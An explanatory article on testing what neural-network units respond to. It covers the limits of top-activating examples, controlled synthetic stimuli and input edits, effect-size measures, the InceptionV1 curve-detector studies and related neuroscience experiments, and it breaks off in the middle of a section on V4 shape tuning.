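# Testing what a network unit responds to with synthetic stimuli and targeted input edits

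## Why top-activating examples give a hypothesis and not a test

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by computing thousands or millions of intermediate numbers. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers track and how the network uses them. Often, a researcher picks one number, looks at the inputs that push it highest, and gives it a label such as "dogs" or "song titles". The label may well be wrong, because those inputs usually share more than one property. To check it, researchers run controlled experiments in which they create or edit inputs so that only the supposed concept varies, and measure how the number changes.

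*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as any function of the input that returns a single number. The simplest example is a neuron. Another is a channel of a convolutional image network, which applies one small filter at every position of the picture. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input, or for one position in an image or one token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Many neurons compute their activation in two steps. They first add up weighted signals from the layer below, which gives the pre-activation, and then apply the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. An activation of zero can therefore result from a slightly or strongly negative pre-activation, and you need the pre-activation to distinguish them.

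A third kind of unit, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature, comes from outside the network. Many researchers suspect that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so that a single neuron helps represent several. An SAE is a small auxiliary network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature with its own activation.

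The easiest way to guess what a unit does is to run a dataset through the network, sort the inputs by the unit's activation and look at the highest-ranked ones, called its top-activating examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field, calls this the simplest method available and classes its results as correlational, meaning that they are hypotheses that still need validation.

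Suppose that an image classifier has a unit whose twenty top images all show dogs in snow. "Dogs" is the obvious label. But the same twenty images support "snow", or "dark shape on a bright ground", and the list cannot choose between them, because in this dataset the properties travel together. (The unit is invented, but the problem is not: many of the images that most excite one curve-detecting neuron of the image classifier InceptionV1 show clocks.)

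The pattern in a unit's top-activating examples can change with the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examines neuron 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT. In data from the website Quora, the neuron's top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they opened with a date and reported an event, and in novels, they described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Across four datasets, neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. The team also tested random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of 25 neurons and 27 of 33 random directions, compared with 4 of 29 randomly drawn sets of sentences. These samples are small, but they suggest that a convincing pattern is easy to find even for an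 arbitrary direction.

Feature visualization avoids relying on dataset images. It starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. *Feature Visualization* (2017) argues that this separates what causes the activation from what merely correlates with the causes. The argument has some merit, since the optimized image need not contain snow just because the dataset's dogs were photographed in winter. But a single optimized image can still mislead. In one example from the same article, a unit's image had eyes and downward curves and looked like the top of a dog's head. When the method had to produce several different images, some had no eyes, and fur texture turned out to be the better description. The unit's dataset examples included a spoon of about the right colour and texture. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN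 Activations?* (2021) tested the causal claim with human subjects and found that the optimized images helped them little more than no images at all, and about as much as natural examples did.

Both methods also use only extreme cases. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) says that one assumption they encourage is that the extreme case represents the unit's ordinary behaviour, which it may not. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a model with a known bias that was visible in the mid-range examples but not in the maximal ones.

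### Crossing dogs with snow

Testing the invented unit on images where each property also occurs without the other would settle the matter. This takes four groups of images. The mean activations below are made up for illustration.

| | Snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| No dog | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Snow raises the unit's mean activation from 1.0 to 6.0 when a dog is in the picture and from 0.5 to 5.5 when there is no dog, so the effect of snow is 5.0 either way. The effect of the dog is 6.0 − 5.5 = 0.5 in snow and 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 elsewhere. The interaction is the difference between the effect of snow with a dog and its effect without one, 5.0 − 5.0 = 0, so the combination adds nothing beyond the two separate effects. The unit responds mainly to snow and slightly to dogs. That slight response is enough to put dogs in snow at the top of the list, especially if the dataset has many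 sled dogs and few empty snowfields.

Another invented unit has a mean of 6.0 for dogs in snow and 0.5 in each of the other three groups. Its top twenty images could be the same as the previous unit's. The interaction is 5.5 − 0 = 5.5, and the unit responds to the combination of snow and dog. The average effects would be misleading, since they are 2.75 each for snow and dog even though neither has any effect alone.

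Sometimes existing data can fill the off-diagonal groups. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding text classifiers that rely on superficial cues, selects training examples that contain a cue but whose correct label differs from the one the cue usually accompanies. It then checks whether the classifier predicts the cue's usual label more often on these examples than on a control group without the cue. *UNMASK* measures the classifier's predictions, but the same logic applies to a unit's activation.

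However, photographs of snow without a dog may be rare in existing data, and those that exist may be wide landscapes, which differ from close-ups of huskies in scale, sharpness and much else. Researchers can make the missing images instead. A synthetic stimulus is an input that someone draws, generates or writes for the test. A targeted input edit inserts, removes or alters one concept in an existing input and leaves the rest as it was. Both need a matched control, which is an input that resembles the test input in everything except the hypothesized concept. Covering the dog with a grey rectangle would not produce a matched control, because the rectangle adds four new edges.

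An edit can also change the wrong thing. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) states that an edit should ideally modify a single concept, and compares two edits meant to change a classifier's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling". One edit alters the mouth so that the person smiles, while the other leaves the mouth alone and makes a watermark more opaque. Judged only by the classifier's answer, both edits would count as successes.

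### Claims inside "this unit detects X"

The four groups show that "dogs" was the wrong label, but they don't fully confirm "snow", because "this unit detects snow" can contain several claims, and each must be tested with its own manipulation.

| Claim | Manipulation | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| X is enough to activate the unit | Add X to inputs that lack it, or show X alone | X is there and the unit stays silent |
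| Activation falls without X | Take X out of inputs that activate the unit | Activation stays high |
| Activation grows with the amount or quality of X | Vary X in small steps | The response is flat or erratic |
| The unit ignores irrelevant properties | Hold X fixed and vary colour, size, background or wording | Activation moves with them |
| Nothing else activates the unit | Search widely among inputs without X | Some of them activate it |

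Researchers usually test the claim about amount or quality with a tuning curve, which plots the unit's activation against one controlled property of the input, such as the orientation of a line or, here, the share of the ground covered by snow.

Some of these claims can be true of a unit while others are false. The conjunction unit loses its activation when an editor removes the dog, but a dog alone doesn't activate it. Another unit might respond equally to snow and white sand. Snow is enough to activate it, and painting the snow out of a ski slope removes the activation, so a researcher who tried only those two manipulations would not learn that sand also activates it.

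In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) combine two of the claims into a stricter one, that the unit activates on all and only the inputs that refer to the concept. An input contradicts this if it is a missed case, which refers to the concept but doesn't activate the unit (their Type I error), or a false activation, which activates the unit without referring to the concept (their Type II error). They found high error rates by this standard in machine-written explanations of language-model neurons.

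Rating the top-activating examples catches only one of these errors. Oikarinen and colleagues show that asking people whether a label fits the top images amounts to measuring recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that contain the concept. Their example is a "pets" unit and six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit activates on the first three. The labels "animal" and "pet" both get a perfect recall of 1, since those three pictures all show animals that are pets. The opposite ratio, the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the unit, is 0.5 for "animal" and 1 for "pet", which shows that "animal" is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues call this ratio precision because they treat the label as a prediction about the unit; when measured on newly made inputs, it is also called sensitivity. Precision alone is not enough either, because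 "dog" also scores 1 even though the unit activates on the cat.

People still rate the top images partly because labelling a whole dataset is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that labelling every image in a dataset for one unit and one explanation, with three raters per image, would cost about 600 dollars. Inputs made for the test are attractive partly because their labels are free.

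### How large a difference counts

A mean activation of 6.0 says little until one knows the unit's usual range. The simplest remedy is to express it in standard deviations of the unit's activations over a natural dataset:

z = (a − μ) / σ

Here a is the activation on the test input, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the dataset. If the snow unit has μ = 0.4 and σ = 0.8, an activation of 6.0 gives z = 7. Activations after a ReLU are often zero with a long tail, so a z of 7 may not be unusual for a unit that fires rarely, even though it would be extremely rare under a normal distribution.

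To compare test inputs with controls, researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference between the two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives the version for two independent groups:

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s, where s = √{[(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)}

M₁ and M₂ are the means, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of inputs. If activations in the two snow groups have a standard deviation of 1.0, the dog's effect there is d = (6.0 − 5.5) / 1.0 = 0.5. This is a medium effect by the usual benchmarks (0.2 small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large), although it is a tenth of snow's effect on the same unit. Lakens calls the benchmarks arbitrary and advises comparing an effect with related ones instead.

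Edited inputs come in before-and-after pairs, so another version of d divides the mean change by the standard deviation of the changes. If pasting a dog into snow scenes raises activation by 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25 across scenes, this version gives 2.0. The unit and the half-point rise are the same as before, but the denominator is smaller because each scene serves as its own control. Readers need to know which version was used to interpret a reported d.

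The third measure uses only the order of the activations. An ROC curve shows, for every possible threshold, what share of test inputs and what share of controls exceed it. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen test input outscores a randomly chosen control, as *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, a guide to the same measure in clinical diagnosis, explains. With Y for a test activation and X for a control activation, and ties counted as half:

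area = P(Y > X) + ½ P(Y = X)

If the test activations are 4, 2 and 0 and the control activations are 1, 0 and 0, the test activation is higher in six of the nine possible pairs and tied in two. Counting each tie as half, the area is 7/9, or about 0.78. An area of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means that every test activation is higher than every control activation, even if only slightly. If the two sets of activations follow bell curves of equal width, the area can be calculated from d, and the dog's d of 0.5 gives an area of about 0.64.

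None of these comparisons shows that a label is broad enough. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues took units with their best-fitting concepts, deleted half of each concept's labels at random, and checked whether the score fell. The difference in means fell for only about 60 percent of units, and the ROC area with activations as the scores (their "inverse AUC") fell for about 53 percent. This happens because most concepts are rare. The inputs that keep their label activate the unit as strongly as before, and those that lose it are too few among the many inactive controls to change the score much. By the same reasoning, if a unit responds to all dogs, a test with generated pictures of huskies will support the label "huskies" just as strongly as a test with assorted dogs supports "dogs".

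### Changing the input and changing the unit

All these manipulations alter the input and record the unit's activation. Researchers can also leave the input alone, set the activation by hand and record what happens to the model's output. Setting the activation to zero is called ablation, and forcing it to a chosen value is one form of steering. Painting the snow out of a photograph and seeing the unit's activation drop from 6.0 to 1.0 shows that snow drives the unit, but not whether the classifier relies on the unit when it answers "husky". Testing that would require ablating the unit on the unedited photograph and checking whether the answer changes.

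Huang and colleagues describe this as the difference between a concept that a unit encodes and one that the model uses. They call tests based on inputs "observational", even though many of the sentences were written for these tests, and reserve "intervention" for changes to the unit. For a neuron that supposedly represents years, the experimenter gives the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replaces the neuron's activation with the one it had for a different year, and checks whether the model's answer fits that other year. The neurons they tested showed little or no such effect.

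A label that passes one kind of test may fail the other. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE features in a toy model whose true features are known, points out that a dictionary direction can match a true feature even if the encoder never activates it when that feature is present. Forcing such a direction to activate could still change the output as its label predicts, and only a test with inputs would show that it stays inactive when the feature is present.

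## Drawn curves and tuning curves in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that researchers at Google introduced in 2014 and trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs with labels such as dog breeds and household objects. Although none of those labels is "curve", ten neurons in an early layer, mixed3b (3b for short), seem to respond to curved lines and edges, each at a different orientation. In 2020, Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and their colleagues at OpenAI published a long study of whether these "curve detectors" really detect curves.

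The team chose curves partly because researchers disagreed about whether neurons have nameable functions. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presents the curve detector as a borderline case, because most of the field accepts that networks contain edge detectors, while many doubt the reported detectors of ears, cars or faces. Curves are also easy to draw. The neurons that respond to them are only a few layers above the pixels, so the team could trace how the network detects curves.

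Much of the detailed work concerns a single neuron, 3b:379, which is channel 379 of the layer. Its activation at each position in the image depends only on the surrounding patch, called its receptive field. Some of the experiments took a lot of manual labour, so the team didn't repeat them for all ten neurons.

"These neurons detect curves" can mean several things, and the team split it into four claims.

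| Claim | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The neurons respond to curves, not to something that accompanies curves | Feature visualization, and attribution to the previous layer |
| Generality | They respond to many kinds of curve, across a wide range of radii and regardless of colour, brightness or texture | Drawn curves |
| Purity | They have no meaningful second function | Hand-labelled photographs, and attribution |
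| Family | Together they cover every orientation | Rotated photographs and drawn curves |

"Causality" here refers to what makes the neuron activate, not to whether the classifier relies on it.

### Feature visualization as causal evidence

The study starts with feature visualization, in which the team optimized an image to activate a curve neuron as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when they added a diversity term, which rewards a batch of images for differing from one another. Olah and his co-authors regard this as causal evidence, because the optimization added everything in the image to raise the activation. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), the same project's study of another group of neurons, applies this argument to every changed pixel.

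This argument is fair about pixels, but the claim is about curves, and the optimized images also contain bright, opposite hues on the two sides of the curve and small lines at right angles to it. By the same reasoning, the hues and lines also raised the activation. We can't tell from the images how much each feature contributed, or whether a curve alone would activate the neuron, so we have to test the neuron on a drawing of a plain curve.

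Even with the diversity term, feature visualization searches for strong activations, so it could also miss a second, unrelated kind of image that activates the neuron only weakly. The team therefore examined photographs next, where weak activations are common.

### The neuron's response to photographs

Neuron 3b:379 has a mean pre-activation of about −200 over the dataset and activates in only about 11 percent of cases. The frequency of activations falls roughly exponentially with their size, so strong activations are very rare.

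The team sampled image patches from across the whole range of activations, including negative pre-activations. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the feature visualization, and weaker ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Around zero, most patches had straight lines or no arcs, and some had curves about 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. The most negative values came from curves turned even further.

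Many of the strongest activations of 3b:379 came from clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. The team tested this possibility with attribution, which divides a neuron's activation among the neurons that feed it. The pre-activation of 3b:379 is a weighted sum over the previous layer, 3a, plus a constant, so each 3a neuron's share is its activation multiplied by its weight. (*Zoom In* notes that this leaves out one ReLU between the two layers, so the split is not quite exact.) The team then ran feature visualization on the whole set of contributions, producing an image of what had excited 3b:379 in a particular photograph. For the clocks, these images suggested that the neuron was responding to the curve of the rim.

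Cammarata also labelled more than 800 patches by hand without seeing the activations. He drew equal numbers from activation bins 100 units wide and used four classes:

- **curve**: a curve close to the preferred orientation that crosses most of the patch;
- **imperfect curve**: a similar curve with a significant defect, such as being too flat or having an angle in it;
- **unrelated**: no curve;
- **opposing curve**: a curve more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

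The classes separated cleanly by activation, although many patches that activated the neuron had neither of the two curve labels. When the team looked at attribution images for those patches, many showed subtle curves that Cammarata had missed. After looking at hundreds of curves, he had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was real. The team concluded that in these cases the neuron was better than a person at detecting curves.

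That may be so, but attribution is weak grounds for correcting the labels. According to *Zoom In*, the network builds these neurons mainly from simpler curve detectors and line detectors in earlier layers. An image assembled from whatever excited 3b:379 will therefore tend to contain curves and lines, whether or not anyone else would recognize a curve in the photograph. Attribution does count against the clock hypothesis, because it shows that curve-related signals produced the activation. But if every apparent false activation can be reinterpreted as a curve that the labeller overlooked, no photograph could count against the hypothesis that 3b:379 detects curves. A second labeller who worked from the same patches without the attribution images would provide a more independent check.

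### Counting activations by size

The strength of the evidence that the neuron detects curves depends considerably on how the labels are summarized. By raw frequency, it looks weak. Strong activations are too rare to see on a plot of how often each activation occurs, and the neuron seems to be weakly active or silent on most patches labelled as curves. The team attributes the weak or absent responses at least partly to labelling errors, so it did not report recall, which this report calls sensitivity (the share of curves on which the neuron activates).

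Even a low rate of labelling errors can make a neuron seem much less sensitive than it is. In an invented example, 1,000 out of a million positions activate the neuron strongly and all of them are curves, while 890,000 leave it silent. If the labeller wrongly marks 1 percent of the silent positions as curves, that adds 8,900 false "missed cases". Even if we ignore the weak activations, the neuron's apparent sensitivity is then 1,000 / 9,900, or about 10 percent, instead of 100 percent.

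The team preferred a measure called contribution to expected value. The neuron's expected (average) activation is the sum, over all activation levels, of each level multiplied by its probability. Each level's term in that sum is its contribution. To find the share that belongs to curves, one combines these terms with the labels:

share of class c = Σ aᵢ pᵢ sᵢ / Σ aᵢ pᵢ

Here aᵢ is the average activation in bin i, pᵢ is the share of all positions that fall in that bin, and sᵢ is the share of the bin's labelled patches that belong to class c. The factor pᵢ corrects for Cammarata labelling the same number of patches from every bin, which greatly over-represents the rare, strong activations. Positions with zero activation contribute nothing.

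In another invented example, 890 of 1,000 positions are silent, 100 have an activation of 20 and 10 have an activation of 300. The weak group contributes 100 × 20 = 2,000 to the total activation, and the strong group contributes 10 × 300 = 3,000. If 20 percent of the weak group and 95 percent of the strong group are curves, curves contribute 400 + 2,850 = 3,250 of the total of 5,000, or 65 percent. They make up only 27 percent of the active positions.

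The real distribution is roughly exponential, so we can use an exact exponential to estimate how much the two measures differ. In an exact exponential distribution, activations more than k times the average active value make up e⁻ᵏ of the active cases but (1 + k)e⁻ᵏ of the total activation. For k = 3, they make up about 5 percent of the cases and 20 percent of the activation.

For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together account for 55 percent of the expected activation. The team uses this measure because large activations influence later layers more than small ones, so contribution roughly indicates how much each part of the activation range matters to the network. They note an exception for max pooling, which passes on only the largest activation in a neighbourhood and so makes strong activations matter even more.

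Weighting by size is sensible, but 55 percent is not overwhelming support for purity. The other 45 percent comes from patches labelled unrelated or opposing, which the team attributes to labelling errors and noisy images that make the neuron misfire. Some of these patches may also contain only straight edges, which are far more common than curves in photographs and belong in the "unrelated" class. The measure also cannot separate a concept from whatever accompanies it. A label like "round object" might also get a high share, since so many of the strongest patches are clocks.

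### Rotating photographs

The orientation of a curve in a photograph isn't measured, but rotating the photograph changes it by a known angle. The team took images that activated one curve neuron, rotated them, and recorded the activations of the whole group. The resulting plot, with one line per neuron, is a joint tuning curve. Each line has a bell-shaped bump around that neuron's preferred orientation, and as one neuron's activation falls, its neighbour's begins to rise.

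Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, give this pattern a mathematical form. Let f(x) be the list of the ten neurons' activations at one position of image x, and let g be a rotation. The group is equivariant if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

On the left, g rotates the image, and on the right, it shifts the entries of the list. If the ten neurons were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart, and turning the image by 36 degrees would move every activation one place along. The activations (5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) would become (1, 5, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The authors say the real neurons satisfy this approximately, and that some such groups have "holes" where a rotated copy is missing.

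The joint tuning curve is good evidence that the neurons are rotated versions of one another, but it doesn't show which feature they detect. Rotating a photograph of a clock turns the tick marks, numerals and shading along with the rim, so ten rotated clock-rim detectors could produce the same bumps. The test also starts from images that already activate a neuron, so it can't identify curves that the neuron fails to respond to.

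### Drawing the curves

Both problems go away if the experimenter draws the curve. Synthetic stimuli have a long history in visual neuroscience, and the team modelled their experiments on earlier ones that looked for curve-detecting cells in the brain. They wrote a program that renders a curve at any orientation and curvature, used it to draw curves across a grid of the two variables, and displayed each neuron's activations as a heatmap.

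Very plain drawings of curves raised the neuron's activation by up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The orientation and curvature of the most effective drawings matched the neuron's feature visualization.

This number is high even for a neuron whose activations have a long tail. If the neuron is silent 89 percent of the time, its activations otherwise follow an exponential distribution exactly, and the standard deviation includes the zeros, then about one position in 570,000 would reach that level. Such a response is exceptionally strong, but photographs in a dataset as large as ImageNet would still produce it occasionally.

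This experiment supports the causality claim much more strongly than the feature visualization does. The drawing contains no clock, wheel or bowl, and the experimenter chose the curve in advance instead of finding it in the result. A curve alone is enough to activate the neuron. Rotating the curve away from the orientation the neuron responds to removes the activation without changing the line, the background or the amount of ink, so each rotated drawing is a matched control for the others.

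In the heatmaps, each neuron's active region is a triangle, narrow where the drawn curves are nearly straight and wide where they bend sharply. It widens because a sharply bent arc contains pieces at many orientations, and one of them is likely to match the neuron's preferred orientation even when the arc as a whole is oriented differently. An arc of length L and radius r turns through L / r radians, so an arc 90 pixels long turns through 86 degrees if its radius is 60 pixels, but only 29 degrees if its radius is 180. A full circle contains every orientation. A broad response to sharp curves therefore doesn't mean that the neuron has lost its preference for one orientation.

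The triangles also have wispy streaks, where a barely perceptible change in orientation or curvature shifts the activation by several standard deviations. The team interprets this as fragility in the neurons and reports the same weakness in other groups, including edge detectors in the network's second layer. They reason that if varying just two properties produces such swings, the much larger space of possible pixel changes probably contains larger ones.

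The wisps limit the generality claim, because the neuron responds to curves over a wide range of radii but not smoothly. A single drawing at a given setting could therefore be seriously misleading. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* mentions one safeguard, varying a second property of the stimulus even when only the first is of interest, to see whether the result for the first holds up. Another would be to draw each curve several times with tiny shifts and report the spread as well as the average.

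The team also used the renderer to change a curve's colour and fill in its shape. The neurons kept responding, as the photographs had suggested. They tolerate many different colours, but according to *Zoom In*, they are somewhat more active when the two sides of a curve have different colours, as the feature visualizations also suggest.

### Angles, edges and small perpendicular lines

A neuron that responds to drawn curves might respond equally well to any shape with the right orientation. This was already a concern because the curve neurons respond partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations. The team couldn't draw every possible shape, so they chose a difficult test using angles, which are two straight lines joined at a corner.

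The heatmap for angles shows two thin lines of activation instead of a filled triangle. Along each line, one leg of the angle lies in the direction of the neuron's preferred curve. Activation is highest where the two lines touch and the angle as a whole most resembles that curve. The team then drew a series of shapes in which the corner was gradually rounded into a smooth arc. At each step, the strongest activation rose and the space between the two lines filled in.

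The team found that a shape activated the neuron more strongly when more of its outline followed the neuron's preferred curve, which supports the idea that activation grows with the quality of the curve. Rounding the corner should have made little difference if the neuron responded to any shape at the right orientation, and the early shapes in the series should not have activated it if it responded only to true curves.

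The drawn shapes show that the unit isn't pure in the strict sense of responding only to curves, since straight edges and corners also activate it. The team makes the weaker claim that the unit has no unrelated second function. They count its responses to edges and angles as natural by-products of the way the network computes curves, and a straight line is a curve of infinite radius. Another InceptionV1 neuron, 4e:55, does have unrelated functions, responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The drawn shapes are consistent with the weaker claim but can't establish it, because a renderer that produces only lines, angles and arcs can't reveal a response to something like fur. The evidence against unrelated functions comes from the photographs and the network's weights, and *Zoom In* concedes that a rare secondary case remains possible.

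The small perpendicular lines in the feature visualizations seem less likely to be by-products of curve detection. The curve neurons become slightly more active when short lines stick out from the curve, inwards or outwards, an effect the team calls combing. They found it in many networks, including some trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes instead of objects. In a faint biological parallel, other researchers used a similar optimization on a neuron in a macaque's visual cortex, and one of the most effective images was a circle with lines protruding from it.

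No one knows why combing occurs. One possibility is that many curves in photographs have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks on a clock. Another is that combing helps the network detect fur. Perpendicular lines might also provide the sharpest contrast with the direction of the curve, or combing could be a side effect of a convenient way to wire the detector. If the first explanation is right, clocks are common among the top images partly because of their tick marks, so the label "clock" was wrong but partly true. The finding from Places365 doesn't rule this out, since photographs of streets and rooms also contain wheels and clocks.

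### Radial tuning curves, gaps and cup rims

A heatmap per neuron becomes unwieldy when comparing several layers, so the team introduced a more compact plot called a radial tuning curve. Direction around the circle shows the orientation of the drawn curve, and distance from the centre shows the neuron's activation. A neuron with one preferred orientation appears as a petal, and a complete family appears as a flower.

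Such a plot requires reducing the responses at each orientation to a single number. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), which applies the method to a newer type of vision network, takes the maximum. Its images contain curves at varying angles and curvatures. It records the highest activation at any position in each image, then keeps the highest value for each angle among all the images with that angle. This is a reasonable way to find out which orientations a unit covers, but it shows little about how consistently the unit responds across curvatures. A unit that responded to only one radius would get the same petal as a unit that responded to every radius, and any wisps would disappear.

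The team drew these plots for curve neurons in four successive layers. Neurons in the earliest layer, conv2d2, respond to small curves and, more weakly, to the same curves rotated by 180 degrees. Neurons in 3a also have these weaker responses, called "echoes". The echoes are gone in 3b, where each neuron responds to one clearly defined range of orientations.

However, the plot for 3b has two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. These gaps count against the claim that the neurons in the family together cover all orientations, and *Zoom In* also describes them as tiling the full 360 degrees. The team says the layer also contains double curve detectors, which respond to curves at two very different orientations and help fill the gaps. This weakens the claim, since the double curve detectors are not rotated copies of the ten neurons. The ten are convincingly versions of the same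 detector, but they don't cover every orientation on their own.

The gaps may reflect the choice of unit more than the network itself. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, found SAE features that respond at several of the missing orientations. In *Structuring Sparsity*, co-written with Cammarata, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) train a dictionary whose elements are small blocks of directions instead of single directions, so that each block can represent a range of related values. They report that the curve neurons in InceptionV1 all read from one continuous curve manifold, a smooth surface within the space of possible activations. On this account, orientation varies continuously in the layer and the ten neurons sample it at ten points, so the layer can represent an orientation even if no neuron is tuned to it. The family claim then seems right about the layer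 but slightly wrong about the ten neurons.

In the next layer, 4a, drawn curves led to a wrong first guess about neuron 4a:406. It looked like a detector of upward-facing curves, but it also responded to curves at two other angles. The extra responses make sense given its photographs, which show the tops of cups and pans from an angle, where a cup's rim appears as an ellipse. The team considers the neuron better described as a detector of tilted three-dimensional circles. They add that choosing between an abstract shape and an everyday object is partly a judgement call in this layer.

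In this case the drawings suggested the wrong label and the photographs corrected it, which is the reverse of what usually happens. A tuning curve measures how the response varies with one property, but only within the set of stimuli that someone chose to draw. If the team's renderer had also produced tilted ellipses, they might have revealed the response to rims, but nobody had a reason to draw them before looking at the photographs. The drawings could in principle have suggested the wrong label for 3b:379 too, but this is less likely because its strong activations on photographs also come from curves, on many different objects.

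### Curve neurons built by hand

A tuning curve describes a neuron's behaviour without explaining it. To explain how InceptionV1's curve neurons work, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2021) examined the network's weights in *Curve Circuits*. They then tested their understanding by setting the weights of an artificial network by hand and comparing its curve neurons with those of InceptionV1.

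The design follows the circuit found in the trained network. Simple edge filters feed early line detectors, which feed better line detectors and small, early curve detectors, and these combine into the full curve detectors in layer 3b. Each full detector has a 5 × 5 grid of weights for each early curve detector. If the early detector has a similar orientation, the positive weights in the grid are arranged in the shape of the curve, so the neuron adds up evidence for a matching piece of curve at each point along the arc. If it has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. Rotating the whole pattern gives the next neuron in the family.

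This explains several earlier observations. Angles partially activated the neuron because one leg supplies evidence along part of the arc. Curves with the opposite orientation produced the most negative pre-activations because they activate the detectors connected to the neuron by negative weights.

Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, calls the result a clean-room reimplementation, meaning that it follows the same principles without copying the original weights. It has hundreds of neurons across five layers and roughly 50,000 parameters. A small Python program set the parameters according to the rules. Rotational symmetry makes this much easier because one pattern works for every orientation.

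To compare the two networks, the team showed both the same drawn curves, over a range of radii and orientations, and recorded the activations. *Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial neurons approximate the natural ones across that range. This tests an explanation more strictly than checking whether a label fits some images, because setting the weights required more than a vague idea of what a curve detector does, and any serious mistake would have shown up as a difference in the tuning.

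The artificial network also strengthens the case for causality, because it was never trained on photographs and so can't have picked up a correlation between curves and clocks. Its neurons are built only from edges, lines and curves, which are enough to reproduce the tuning, though the original neurons may also rely on other features. *Zoom In* reports no sign of a second cause of activation in the natural neurons' weights, but says its authors don't understand the role of many smaller weights.

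The hand-built neurons agree with InceptionV1's on drawn curves, but only InceptionV1's are robust to changes in colour and texture. The team had worked out how the network finds a curve in a clean drawing, but had not rebuilt the part that lets the network find the same curve in a photograph.

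## Other units tested with drawn stimuli, and the dispute over artificial inputs

The curve-detector team took the idea of drawn stimuli from neuroscience, where researchers have used simple shapes since the 1950s to find out what single brain cells respond to. They record how often a cell fires while an animal looks at a shape, then change the shape and record again. This is much like testing an artificial unit, except that a cell's responses are noisy and recording time is short.

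### Slits of light and curved outlines

For *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959), Hubel and Wiesel shone patches of light into the eyes of anaesthetized cats while recording from cells in the striate cortex, an early stage of visual processing. They studied 45 cells closely, for two to nine hours each.

One of these cells responded weakly to a small round spot in the middle of its receptive field, and not at all to a large spot covering the whole field. A narrow vertical slit of light made it fire strongly, but the same slit had no effect when horizontal. Turning the slit doesn't change its size or brightness, so each orientation is a matched control for the others, as with the rotated curves in InceptionV1.

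The cell's responses to small spots explained this preference. Light in a vertical strip at the centre excited the cell, and light on either side inhibited it. A vertical slit fits inside the strip, while a horizontal one falls mostly on the inhibitory flanks. Hubel and Wiesel (1968), in *Receptive fields and functional architecture of monkey striate cortex*, found very similar cells in monkeys, which on average had smaller receptive fields and were more sensitive to orientation.

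Hubel and Wiesel found a stimulus that worked partly by luck. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, the cells did not fire when they first tried round light and dark spots. In 1958, after several hours of recording from one cell, they slid a black dot into their instrument and the cell began firing rapidly. Some cells in the 1959 study responded only to moving light, so an experimenter using only stationary slits would have judged them unresponsive.

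Choosing stimuli is harder in area V4, further along the visual pathway, where many cells respond to shapes more complex than a bar. Pasupathy and Connor (2001), in *Shape Representation in Area V4*, made the choice manageable by building every shape from sharp points, convex curves and concave curves. They combined these parts into 366 closed shapes, counting rotations, and recorded the responses of 109 cells in two monkeys, usually showing each shape five times.

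No cell responded to just one kind of shape. One of them fired for crescents, triangles, teardrops and four-pronged shapes, but nearly all of its favourites had a convex projection at the bottom left, and sharp points worked best. Pasupathy and Connor therefore described each piece of a shape's outline by two numbers. The first is its curvature, scaled to run from −1 (a sharp notch) through 0 (a straight edge) to 1 (a sharp point). The second is its angular position around the shape's centre, with 0° at the right and 90° at the top. Their model predicts the response R to a shape from the piece that best matches the cell's preferences:

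R = k · maxⱼ { exp[−(cⱼ − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²] · exp[−(aⱼ − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²] }

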